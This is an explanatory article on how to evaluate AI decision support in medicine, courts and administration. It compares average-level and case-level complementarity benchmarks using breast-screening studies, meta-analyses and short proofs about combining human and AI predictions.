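# Case-level and average-level evaluation of AI decision support in medicine, courts and public administration

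## AI decision support and what it is compared with

In AI decision support, an AI system gives a person a prediction or recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist in a breast screening program may find nothing suspicious in a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), while an AI system rates the same images highly suspicious. The radiologist must then decide whether to keep the first reading or send the woman for more tests, before anyone knows whether she has cancer.

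In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied AI support for radiologists at 12 German sites. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist called them unsuspicious but the software had rated them highly suspicious, an alert marked the doubtful region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist reading their images used the software, and the alert came up for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those cancers might have been found anyway, since two radiologists read every examination. The software also tagged images as normal for 20 women whose cancer was found because radiologists looked further.

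Whether the human or the AI tends to be right when they disagree depends on the task. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examines X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a brittle-bone disease. In 86 instances, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI tool, and they were right in 76 of them. Routinely deferring to the tool in these disagreements would have caused far more errors than it prevented.

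The same arrangement exists outside radiology. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) cite systems that predict which patients will return to hospital and systems that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge deciding on bail. They also give the usual reasons for leaving a person in charge: full automation is risky where the stakes are high, and in some fields law or ethics rules it out.

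### Scoring a decision

Evaluating the radiologist, the software or the two together requires a ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which is often not known until later. A biopsy can show whether a woman whom the radiologist recalls has cancer, but for a woman sent home, the only evidence may be a tumour that appears a year or two later.

The choice of ground truth can greatly change an AI system's scores. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), some of them from Google, ran Google's mammography system on old scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system flagged 54.1% of the 2,001 cancers that doctors found within 39 months, but 91.3% of the 876 that had been found at the original screening.

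A false negative is a woman with cancer whom the reader passes as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy woman whom the reader flags. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader passes. In Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first radiologist to read each scan. The software caught roughly 200 more cancers and produced roughly 1,000 more false positives.

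Whether the radiologists or the software did better depends on the choice of loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was on one case, with zero for a right answer. The simplest loss counts every error as 1. By this measure the radiologists did better, with around 6,600 errors against 7,400 for the software (calculated from the published rates), because healthy women outnumber ill ones by more than fifty to one. But few people would consider a needless recall as bad as a missed cancer. If a missed cancer counts for more than about five false alarms, the software has the lower average loss.

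Loss can also be calculated when the prediction is a probability. A common choice is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the woman has cancer and 0 if she does not. If the software puts her chance of cancer at 80% and she has cancer, the loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If she does not have cancer, it is (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64.

A system that gives probabilities is calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the scans it scores at 10% should turn out to be cancer. A radiologist who sees "10%" on the screen needs this to be true for the kind of patient being examined. Kelly and colleagues checked calibration group by group and found no worrying gaps at the settings in use, though the system somewhat over-called women of Asian ethnicity and women in their fifties, mostly at other settings.

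The software also needs a cut-off score above which it recommends recall, and the right cut-off can change over time. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using scans from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023 without affecting patients. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked cancers above healthy scans about as well as before. After about two weeks the team changed the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

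### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

Once evaluators have chosen a loss function, they can compare the radiologist alone, the software alone, and the radiologist with the software. Researchers call the person and the AI system together a team and judge the team by the final decision.

Many evaluations compare only two of the three options, which are the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. Eisemann and colleagues compared radiologists with and without the software, and estimated that they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for that choice. The software in this German study leaves uncertain scans to the radiologist, so it doesn't produce a complete set of AI-only readings. Kelly and colleagues' main result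 compares the software alone with the radiologist alone. Neither comparison shows whether a radiologist who consults the software does better than both the radiologist alone and the software alone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl studied how clinicians' judgement compares with statistical prediction. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns two of his ideas into formal conditions. The first is that the algorithm beats the clinician both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. The second is that in some uncommon cases the clinician is right and the algorithm is wrong. Both conditions can hold at once, and then a team of the two has something to gain even though the algorithm is clearly stronger.

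For a long time, developers usually tried to make an AI system as accurate as possible by itself and paid little attention to how well it worked with a person. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argued that this can be the wrong target. If a person must decide each time whether to accept a recommendation or solve the task alone, predictable behaviour may be worth a small loss of accuracy. In the paper's experiments, teams got better results when the system was trained for the team's expected result than when it was trained for accuracy alone.

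Bansal and colleagues then made the test explicit by asking for "complementary performance", in which the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. They were responding to earlier studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. In those studies, the explanations helped people, but the AI alone would have done even better. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1%, the team 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. In another, predicting house prices, the average error was $331,000 for people, $232,000 for the team and $200,000 for the AI. Both results would look like successes if the team were compared only with people working alone.

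Their own experiments gave teams a fairer chance by using items on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. In every condition, teams performed better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve team performance over a plain display of the AI's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. The experiments show that complementary performance is possible, but they give little indication of how often to expect it in a hospital, because the tasks needed no special training and similar accuracy makes it easier for a team to outperform both members.

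Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, state the condition in terms of average loss, which must be strictly lower for the team than for either the person or the AI alone. In their account, the team may gain because the person and the AI have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the software has only the image, or because they process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with the help of an AI that used tables of data. The people could also see a photograph of the house, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. But in the vast majority of the studies they survey, people do better with a good AI system than without it, and the team still does worse than the AI alone.

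The field now mostly calls a team's success at beating its members complementarity. Campagner and colleagues call it synergy.

### Averages and single cases

The usual test is whether the human-AI team has a lower average loss over all cases than both the person alone and the AI alone. This average-level benchmark compares the team with the best fixed component, meaning the single decision-maker, human or AI, with the lower average loss when used on every case.

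Hemmer and colleagues give an invented example that shows how much such a test can leave out. Of 25 cases, the AI alone gets 13 wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The team passes the test because it gets only 9 wrong, fewer than the AI's 13. But choosing the right answer whenever either member had it would leave only 5 errors. On 8 cases the AI is wrong and the person is right, but the team uses the person's answer on just 3 of them. The team also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI has right. In total, the team's decision is wrong on 7 cases where a right answer was available. It partly offsets these errors by solving 3 of the 5 cases that both members get wrong.

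Kelly and colleagues used real screening data to simulate what would happen if their software replaced the second of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The new arrangement found 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, 215 of them high-risk, and missed 40 that they had found, 35 of them high-risk. On average this is a large gain, and a health service could reasonably want it, even though 40 women would have a cancer missed that the old arrangement would have caught.

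Final human review can also overturn correct answers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study in which 22 readers settled 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, the step in which radiologists decide whether a flagged woman should be called back. The readers rejected many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled its flags for some women whose cancers appeared later.

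People who work on complementarity are increasingly dissatisfied with the average test. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, list several weaknesses. The result depends on ground truth, so it arrives after the decisions and cannot help a radiologist decide whom to believe on a current case. The test is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor system can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An overall gain can hide losses in a subgroup. The test also ignores the time and effort the gain required, which matter in screening. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations the software had rated highly suspicious and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. Some of these complaints apply equally to a comparison on each case, which also has to wait for the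 ground truth.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, challenges the average-level benchmark and proposes a case-level benchmark instead. It takes the best prediction available on each case, whoever made it, and averages the losses of those predictions. In the 25-case example, the team made 9 errors, which is better than the average-level benchmark of 13 but worse than the case-level benchmark of 5.

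Ferrario considers the case-level benchmark useful wherever errors on single cases matter, and he names the kinds of work he has in mind:

- medical diagnosis, triage (deciding who needs care first) and review
- judicial or administrative decision support
- safety-critical monitoring of models

He extends the point to settings where several AI systems make predictions about the same case. He thinks averages may be enough in lower-stakes or large-scale settings if the realistic alternative is to use one fixed component for every case and people mainly care about average performance. He warns that even then, the average-level benchmark can overstate complementarity.

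Ferrario calls both benchmarks legitimate answers to different questions, and his conclusion about high-stakes work is conditional. He names the fields in a single sentence and leaves tests on real human-AI data to future work. Breast screening fits both of his descriptions. It is medical diagnosis, where a missed cancer can be fatal, but it is also a large-scale programme, and a health service that considers replacing its second reader with software is choosing one arrangement for hundreds of thousands of women. The high stakes favour the case-level benchmark, while the choice of a single arrangement favours the average, so calling a field "high-stakes" does not by itself settle which standard it needs.

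## The average-level and the case-level benchmark

Both benchmarks are computed from the same records. Suppose a hospital has scored n past cases. On case i, hᵢ is the loss of the person working alone, aᵢ is the loss of the AI system alone, and tᵢ is the loss of the team's final decision. H, A and T are their averages over all n cases.

To get the average-level score, take the smaller of the two members' average losses and subtract the team's average loss:

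average-level score = min(H, A) − T

To get the case-level score, take the smaller of the two members' losses on each case, average those smaller losses, and subtract the team's average loss:

case-level score = M − T, where M = (1/n) Σ min(hᵢ, aᵢ)

For the average-level benchmark, the evaluator averages each team member's performance over all cases and then picks the better member. For the case-level benchmark, the evaluator picks the better member on each case and then averages the results. A score above zero counts as complementarity on the benchmark used, and a score below zero means that the team did worse than that benchmark.

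In Hemmer and colleagues' 25-case example, with a loss of 1 for every error, the average-level score is 13/25 − 9/25, or +0.16. The case-level score is 5/25 − 9/25, or −0.16.

The average-level formula is the usual one, though it comes in several forms. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, write it for types of case, each weighted by how common it is. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, require the team to be right more often than its more accurate member, which is the same test if every error has a loss of 1. But their definition requires only that some rule for combining the two members' answers and confidence would pass, so it describes what a pair could achieve, which may be more than a real team achieves.

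Ferrario extends both formulas to teams with more than two members. Adding a member makes the average-level benchmark harder to beat only if that member has a lower average loss than everyone else, but it makes the case-level benchmark harder to beat if the member does better than everyone else on even one case. The two benchmarks could therefore differ greatly in a clinic where three doctors and two AI systems look at every scan.

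### Why the case-level score is never higher

Ferrario's proof takes three lines:

1. On every case, the smaller of the two losses is no larger than the person's loss, so M ≤ H.
2. It is also no larger than the AI's loss, so M ≤ A.
3. M is therefore no larger than min(H, A), and subtracting T from both sides gives M − T ≤ min(H, A) − T.

The two scores are equal only if one member is at least as good as the other on every case. For example, if the software's loss is never larger than the radiologist's, picking the better member on each case gives the same score as picking the software for all cases. If each member is better on at least one case, the case-level benchmark is harder to beat.

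When the AI has the lower average loss, the gap between the benchmarks, A − M, is the average loss that a hospital could avoid by switching from the AI to the person on exactly those cases where the person does better. In the 25-case example, the person is right on 8 of the AI's 13 errors, so the gap is 8/25, or 0.32, which is the distance between +0.16 and −0.16. The gap is close to zero when one member is nearly always better and largest when the members have very different strengths, which is also when they have the most to gain from working together.

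### Two cases worked through

Ferrario illustrates the difference with two cases. The person has a loss of 0 on the first and 4 on the second, and the AI has the reverse. Each has an average loss of 2, so the average-level benchmark is 2. On each case, one of them has a loss of 0, so the case-level benchmark is 0.

| | Loss on case 1 | Loss on case 2 | Average loss | Average-level score | Case-level score |
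|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 4 | 2 | | |
| AI alone | 4 | 0 | 2 | | |
| Team that compromises | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Team that always picks the better member | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The compromising team's losses come from squared errors when one member is exactly right, the other is off by 2, and the team splits the difference. This halves the average loss for a hospital that would otherwise rely on one member throughout. But in both cases one member was exactly right, and the team's answer was worse.

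The team that always picks the better member scores +2 on the average-level benchmark and 0 on the case-level benchmark. Ferrario regards this team's choices as the best possible use of the available predictions, but not as an improvement on them. He also proves that a team which always adopts one of its members' predictions can score at most zero at the case level. A negative score measures how much such a team lost by picking the wrong member.

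### What the choice of benchmark changes

The team's decisions affect T but not min(H, A) or M. As long as the members and the cases stay the same, each benchmark is a constant, and the team's score is that constant minus the team's average loss. Both benchmarks therefore rank all team designs in the same order.

For example, a hospital might test two ways of displaying an alert, with the same radiologists, software and scans. The display with the lower average loss will score higher on both benchmarks, by the same margin. Ferrario points this out for squared loss, but it follows from the formulas for any loss. If a redesign cut the team's errors from 9 to 7 in the 25-case example, the average-level score would rise from +0.16 to +0.24 and the case-level score from −0.16 to −0.08.

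The pass mark does differ between the two benchmarks. In that example, a team passes the average-level test with 12 errors or fewer and the case-level test with 4 or fewer. A designer can use either benchmark to find the best display, but a buyer who wants to know whether the team is good enough may get opposite answers from the two.

The order can also change when the members or the cases differ, as they do between hospitals. Donahue and colleagues give invented examples in which doctors use an algorithm to grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Two types of patient are equally common, and in the model all patients of the same type have the same losses. The table presents two of these examples as hospitals, North and South.

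| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, patient type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| North, patient type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| North, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| South, patient type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| South, patient type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| South, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors have the same average loss at both hospitals, and so do the algorithms. On the average-level benchmark, South passes with +0.05 and North fails with −0.03. On the case-level benchmark, both fail, but North does better, with about −0.10 against −0.18 for South. South's doctors and algorithm differ more in their strengths, so perfect choices between them would have reduced the average loss to 0.275, compared with 0.425 at North.

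North has the higher case-level score, but its patients are not better off, because South's final decisions are closer to the truth for both types of patient. South scores lower because it left more of its potential unused. Similarly, if an update greatly improves a hospital's software, the benchmark becomes harder to beat, and the team's score can fall even though the team makes fewer errors than before. Comparisons between sites or years therefore need the average loss as well as the score.

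South also shows that a team can pass the average-level test without beating its better member on either type of patient. For both types, the team's loss lies between the doctors' and the algorithm's. The team's average loss is lower than both of theirs only because the doctors give more weight to the algorithm for the patients it grades well and to their own judgement for the others.

### From averages to limits on single cases

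Despite its name, the case-level score is an average, so a good result on one case can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the person has losses of 1 and 4 on two cases, the AI has losses of 4 and 1, and the team has losses of 0 and 1.5. The best available loss is 1 on each case, and the team's average loss is 0.75, so the case-level score is +0.25. The team passes the stricter test even though its loss on case 2 is 0.5 higher than the AI's alone.

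The case-level score is the team's average gain over the best available prediction minus its average shortfall. In the 25-case example, the team gains on 3 cases and falls short on 7, so its score is (3 − 7)/25, or −0.16.

If the cases are patients, a gain for one does nothing for the other. Someone who wants to protect individual patients needs a standard that limits the shortfalls themselves. This leads to a ladder of four standards, each paying closer attention to single cases:

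1. The team's average loss is lower than each member's average loss.
2. The team's average loss is lower than the average of the best available loss on each case.
3. The team falls short by more than a set margin on no more than a set share of cases, such as 5%.
4. The team does not fall short by more than a set margin on any case.

A casewise guarantee is a promise to meet standard 4 on future cases, and it requires much more than having met the standard on every past case. The table below compares the examples so far. Their losses are in different units, so the sizes of the scores and shortfalls are not comparable between rows.

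| Team | Average-level score | Case-level score | Share of cases with a shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises (losses 1 and 1) | +1 | −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Always picks the better member | +2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Losses 0 and 1.5 | +1.75 | +0.25 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 25-case example | +0.16 | −0.16 | 28% | 1 |
| South hospital | +0.05 | −0.18 | 100% | 0.24 |

Meeting a higher standard does not always mean meeting the ones below it. The team that always picks the better member never falls short, but it only ties with the case-level benchmark. The team with losses of 0 and 1.5 beats that benchmark but falls short on half its cases. Limiting the share of cases on which a team falls short does not limit the size of the shortfalls, so a team could fall short on only 5% of cases and still have a poor average. When decisions are simply right or wrong, each shortfall is exactly 1,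 so a team that falls short on at most 5% of cases has a case-level score of at least −0.05.

Evaluators can also compare the human and the AI within groups of cases, such as patient groups. If they pick the better of the two in each group and then average the results, the benchmark lies between min(H, A) and M. Splitting the groups further can make it harder to beat, but never easier.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, made the comparison separately for each person. In their classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Players who saw a language model's recommendations scored 0.534 on average (higher is better), compared with 0.466 for players who saw only the output of a conventional stock-control formula and 0.482 for the language model alone. The players with AI recommendations therefore passed the average-level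 test. But this could have happened if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, with no one doing better than both the AI and their own unaided play.

To find out, Baek and colleagues wanted to compare each player's result using the AI with the better of the player's unaided result and the AI's own. They couldn't do this directly, since nobody played the same round both with and without the AI. But by comparing the aided and unaided groups, they could work out the minimum share of players who did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. To take invented numbers, suppose the AI alone scores below 0.5, and 70% of aided players score above 0.5 but only 30% of unaided players do. Then at least 40% of players must have gained in this way. In the real data, the minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the round. So some players did gain, but the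 comparison doesn't show how many did worse than they or the AI would have done alone.

### How often teams pass the average-level test

Most experiments report averages, so most of the evidence concerns the average-level test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine different measures, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

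On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64).

The pooled average doesn't show how often teams pass. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both members in 140 of 315 results, or 44.4%, including wins small enough to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis for a success rate of 30%, which is hard to reconcile with this count. Even if teams had failed in all 55 remaining results, the 140 successes would be 38% of all 370.

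The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, teams tended to beat both members (g = 0.46). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 results, and in those cases teams tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, better software will not by itself produce more teams that pass.

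The type of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss in tasks that involved choosing between options or giving a number (g = −0.27), as diagnosis and bail decisions do. They seemed to show a gain in tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

The test is slightly too strict in small experiments because the researchers use the same data to identify the better member and to score the team. A member can therefore set the benchmark partly through luck. The effect is largest when the two members are about equally good, and it is unlikely to explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was well ahead.

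The results for teams appeared to be improving, from g = −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. A later update on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) gives little sign that this continued. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Teams again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without 8 outlying experiments).

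The comparison with the better member uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, but found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

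Human–AI teams might do better in workplaces where people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on outcomes. Those that did had somewhat better team results, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with better team performance when participants also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. These findings are less encouraging for breast screening, where feedback on missed cancers comes late.

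Accuracy is also a crude measure for high-stakes work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) give radiology and bail as examples where rare errors can be extremely harmful. In such work, a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if the AI alone is more accurate. They suggest weighting errors by how much harm they do, and they also consider it appropriate in these settings to compare people using AI with people alone. That comparison is an easier test than the average-level benchmark, whereas Ferrario recommends a harder one for much the same kind of work.

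A success rate for the case-level benchmark can't be calculated from either meta-analysis, because both use averages and M requires each member's loss on every case. But a team that fails the average-level test must also fail the case-level test, so at least 175 of the 315 accuracy results in the 2024 data (55.6%) would be failures at the case level too. The averages don't show how many of the other 140 would also fail.

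## When a combined decision can beat the best available prediction

A team that picks the better prediction on every case only matches the case-level benchmark. To beat it, the team must sometimes produce an answer better than any its members offered. Ferrario works out which ways of combining predictions can do this, and the result depends on whether the task calls for a number or a yes-or-no answer.

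### Choosing one of the predictions

The simplest way to combine two predictions is to adopt one of them, as a radiologist does who either keeps the first reading or accepts the software's alert. Ferrario's proof that such a team can't beat the case-level benchmark has three steps:

1. On any case, the team's answer is one member's prediction, so the team has the same loss as that member.
2. That loss can't be lower than the lowest loss among the members on that case.
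3. This holds on every case, so the team's average loss can't be lower than the average of those lowest losses, which is the case-level benchmark.

The proof applies to any task, any loss function and any number of members, however accurate they are. It also covers chains of consultation. If a doctor chooses between two colleagues' opinions and a specialist then chooses between the chosen opinion and the AI's, the final answer is still one of the original predictions.

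Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", in which a person follows the AI's advice when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. A team that did this on every case would score zero.

In a yes-or-no decision, a team can gain on the case-level benchmark only where both members are wrong and the final decision is right. If the radiologist and the software disagree about recalling a woman, either decision matches one of them. If they agree, the only alternative is to overrule both. Tasks with more than two possible answers offer more opportunities to gain because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, the team may settle on an answer that neither member proposed.

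Clinicians sometimes correct an error that the AI also made. In the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyse, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three datasets (spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions), the clinician's first diagnosis and the AI's answer were both wrong 1,619 times, and the final decision was right 307 of those times (19%). In the other four datasets, it was right only 9 times out of 1,082. The counts don't show what changed the clinicians' minds, though seeing the AI's answer may have prompted a second look.

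Overruling a shared answer is also risky. Across all seven datasets, clinicians corrected 316 shared errors but abandoned 278 shared right answers. The team beat both of its members on average only in the three datasets with frequent corrections, but it would have done so in all three even without the corrections.

Campagner and colleagues prove that a team can pass the average-level test without overruling any answer the person and the AI share. The team needs to be right more often than wrong both when it sides with the person against the AI and when it sides with the AI against the person. On yes-or-no decisions, the same team can't score above zero at the case level, because its answer always matches the person's or the AI's.

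### Numerical estimates

Suppose a tumour is 10 mm wide. A radiologist measures 8 mm and the software measures 12 mm. Each measurement has a squared loss of 4, so the case-level benchmark is 4. The average measurement is 10 mm, which has a loss of 0, so the team scores +4.

The average is closer to the true value of 10 than either measurement because the two errors go in opposite directions. If the measurements had been 11 and 12, no weighted average could have been closer than 11. A simple average beats the closer estimate only if the larger error is also less than three times the smaller one. With measurements of 9 and 14, the average is 11.5, which is further from 10 than 9 is.

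If a team uses the same weights on every case, Ferrario's formula gives the best weights for a set of past cases. Let eᵢ be the AI's error on case i, meaning its estimate minus the truth. Let dᵢ be the person's disagreement with the AI, meaning the person's estimate minus the AI's. If the person's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the team's error is eᵢ + w·dᵢ. The sum of the squared errors is

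Σeᵢ² + 2w Σeᵢdᵢ + w² Σdᵢ²

and it is smallest when

w = −Σeᵢdᵢ / Σdᵢ²

In the tumour example, the AI's error is +2 and the disagreement is −4, so the best weight is 8/16, or 0.5.

The team mixes the two estimates only if this weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, which requires two things:

- **The disagreement must point against the AI's error.** The person must tend to give lower numbers than the AI where the AI is too high, and higher numbers where it is too low. Otherwise the best weight for the person is 0.
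- **The disagreement must be large enough.** Suppose the truth is 10, the AI's estimate is 12 and the person's is 11. The person has moved in the right direction but not far enough. The formula gives a weight of 2, and since the weight can't exceed 1, the best choice is to use the person's estimate alone.

When both conditions hold, the best mix has a lower average loss than either member, so it passes the average-level test. It can still fail the case-level test. In the earlier two-case example, both conditions hold and the team that splits the difference is using the best possible mix, but it fails the case-level test.

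Ferrario also expresses the result geometrically. The AI's errors across all cases form one arrow and the person's disagreements form another, with an angle θ between them. When both conditions hold, the best mix leaves a share of the AI's squared error equal to sin²θ. None of the squared error remains if the arrows point in opposite directions, and half remains if the angle is 135°.

Ferrario illustrated this with a model that estimated house values for 5,160 Californian districts, paired with invented human estimates. When the human disagreement reinforced the AI's error or was at right angles to it, the best combination used only the AI's estimates. When the disagreement opposed the error but was too small, the best combination used only the human estimates. Mixing the two beat the case-level benchmark in the two scenarios where the disagreement opposed the error and was large enough.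 Ferrario built the human estimates from the true values, so the exercise illustrates the formula but gives no evidence about real people.

The case-level benchmark is demanding even for numerical estimates. Suppose the person and the AI are equally accurate, their errors follow a bell curve around zero, and each has an average squared error of 1. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has an average squared error of 0.5, well below the average-level benchmark of 1. But the case-level benchmark is about 0.36, because in many cases one of the two estimates is close. The average beats it only if the correlation between their errors is below about −0.24, which means one must tend to be too high when the other is too low.

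In practice, people and AI systems may tend to err in the same direction. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that people and AI systems may share errors in scientific work partly because they rely on the same literature, data and assumptions.

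Byun and Wilder also show why this matters to someone unsure how good the AI is. If the AI's estimates are at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, some way of using the estimates is guaranteed to do better on average than the person alone. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. This result does not compare the combined decision with either benchmark.

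In a group of more than two, the order of consultation can also change the combined estimate. If two doctors average their estimates and then average the result with the AI's, the AI gets half the weight. If one doctor instead averages with the AI first, and that result is then averaged with the other doctor's estimate, the AI gets only a quarter.

### Probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome

Averaging works for the tumour's width because the truth can lie between the two estimates. When the question is whether a woman has cancer, the truth is 0 or 1 and every probability lies between them, so the person and the AI always err in the same direction.

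Suppose a patient has cancer, and her doctor puts the probability at 0.7 while the AI puts it at 0.6. Their average, 0.65, is better than the AI's prediction but worse than the doctor's. The same is true of any weighted average that gives some weight to both.

Ferrario's theorem generalises the example. It has two conditions:

- **The rule stays between its inputs.** The team's probability is never below the lowest input or above the highest. Ferrario calls this internality, and every weighted average has it.
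- **More probability on the truth never raises the loss.** If the answer is "yes", moving from 0.6 to 0.7 can't make the loss worse. Squared loss meets this condition, and so does log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

The proof is again short:

1. If the answer is "yes", the member with the highest probability has the lowest loss.
2. The team's probability can't be higher than that member's, so its loss can't be lower.
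3. If the answer is "no", the same argument applies to the member with the lowest probability.
4. The team therefore never beats the best available prediction on any case, and so it can't beat the average of those predictions either.

The result holds for any number of members and any order of consultation. Ferrario extends it to questions with more than two possible answers, using log loss. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a separate result about average accuracy.

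Averaged probabilities can still pass the average-level test. Suppose two women both have cancer. The person puts their probabilities of cancer at 0.9 and 0.4, and the AI puts them at 0.4 and 0.9. The person and the AI each have an average squared loss of 0.185. The averaged probability is 0.65 for both women, with a loss of about 0.12, so the team scores about +0.06 at the average level. At the case level it scores about −0.11, because for each woman either the person or the AI gave a probability of 0.9, which has a loss of only 0.01.

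### Going beyond both probabilities

A team can avoid the theorem's limit by using a rule whose output sometimes falls outside the range of its inputs. Ferrario's example uses log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The rule averages the two members' log-odds and then multiplies the result by a number greater than 1. Because a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, the multiplication pushes the combined probability away from 50%.

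Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 have log-odds of about 0.85 and 0.41. Their equal-weight average is about 0.63, and doubling it gives about 1.25, or a probability of about 0.78. This is the same as multiplying the odds, which gives 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, or 3.5 to 1.

| Prediction | Probability of "yes" | Squared loss if "yes" | Squared loss if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| AI | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
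| Average | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Amplified | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The amplified prediction beats both members if the answer is "yes" and is worse than both if it is "no". Over many cases like this one, it would beat the case-level benchmark only if the answer were "yes" in more than about 86% of them, and the amplified prediction itself implies only 78%. The benchmark is hard to beat because it uses the person's 0.7 whenever the answer is "yes" and the AI's 0.6 whenever it is "no". Amplification has a better chance when the members agree. If both had predicted 0.65, the rule would again give about 0.78, and it would beat the benchmark if the answer were "yes" in 78% of cases.

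Whether amplification makes sense depends on how much evidence the two predictions share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined prediction is 3/4 if they saw different flips, since there have then been two heads, but still 2/3 if they saw the same flip. Doubling the log-odds would give 4/5, which is too high in both cases.

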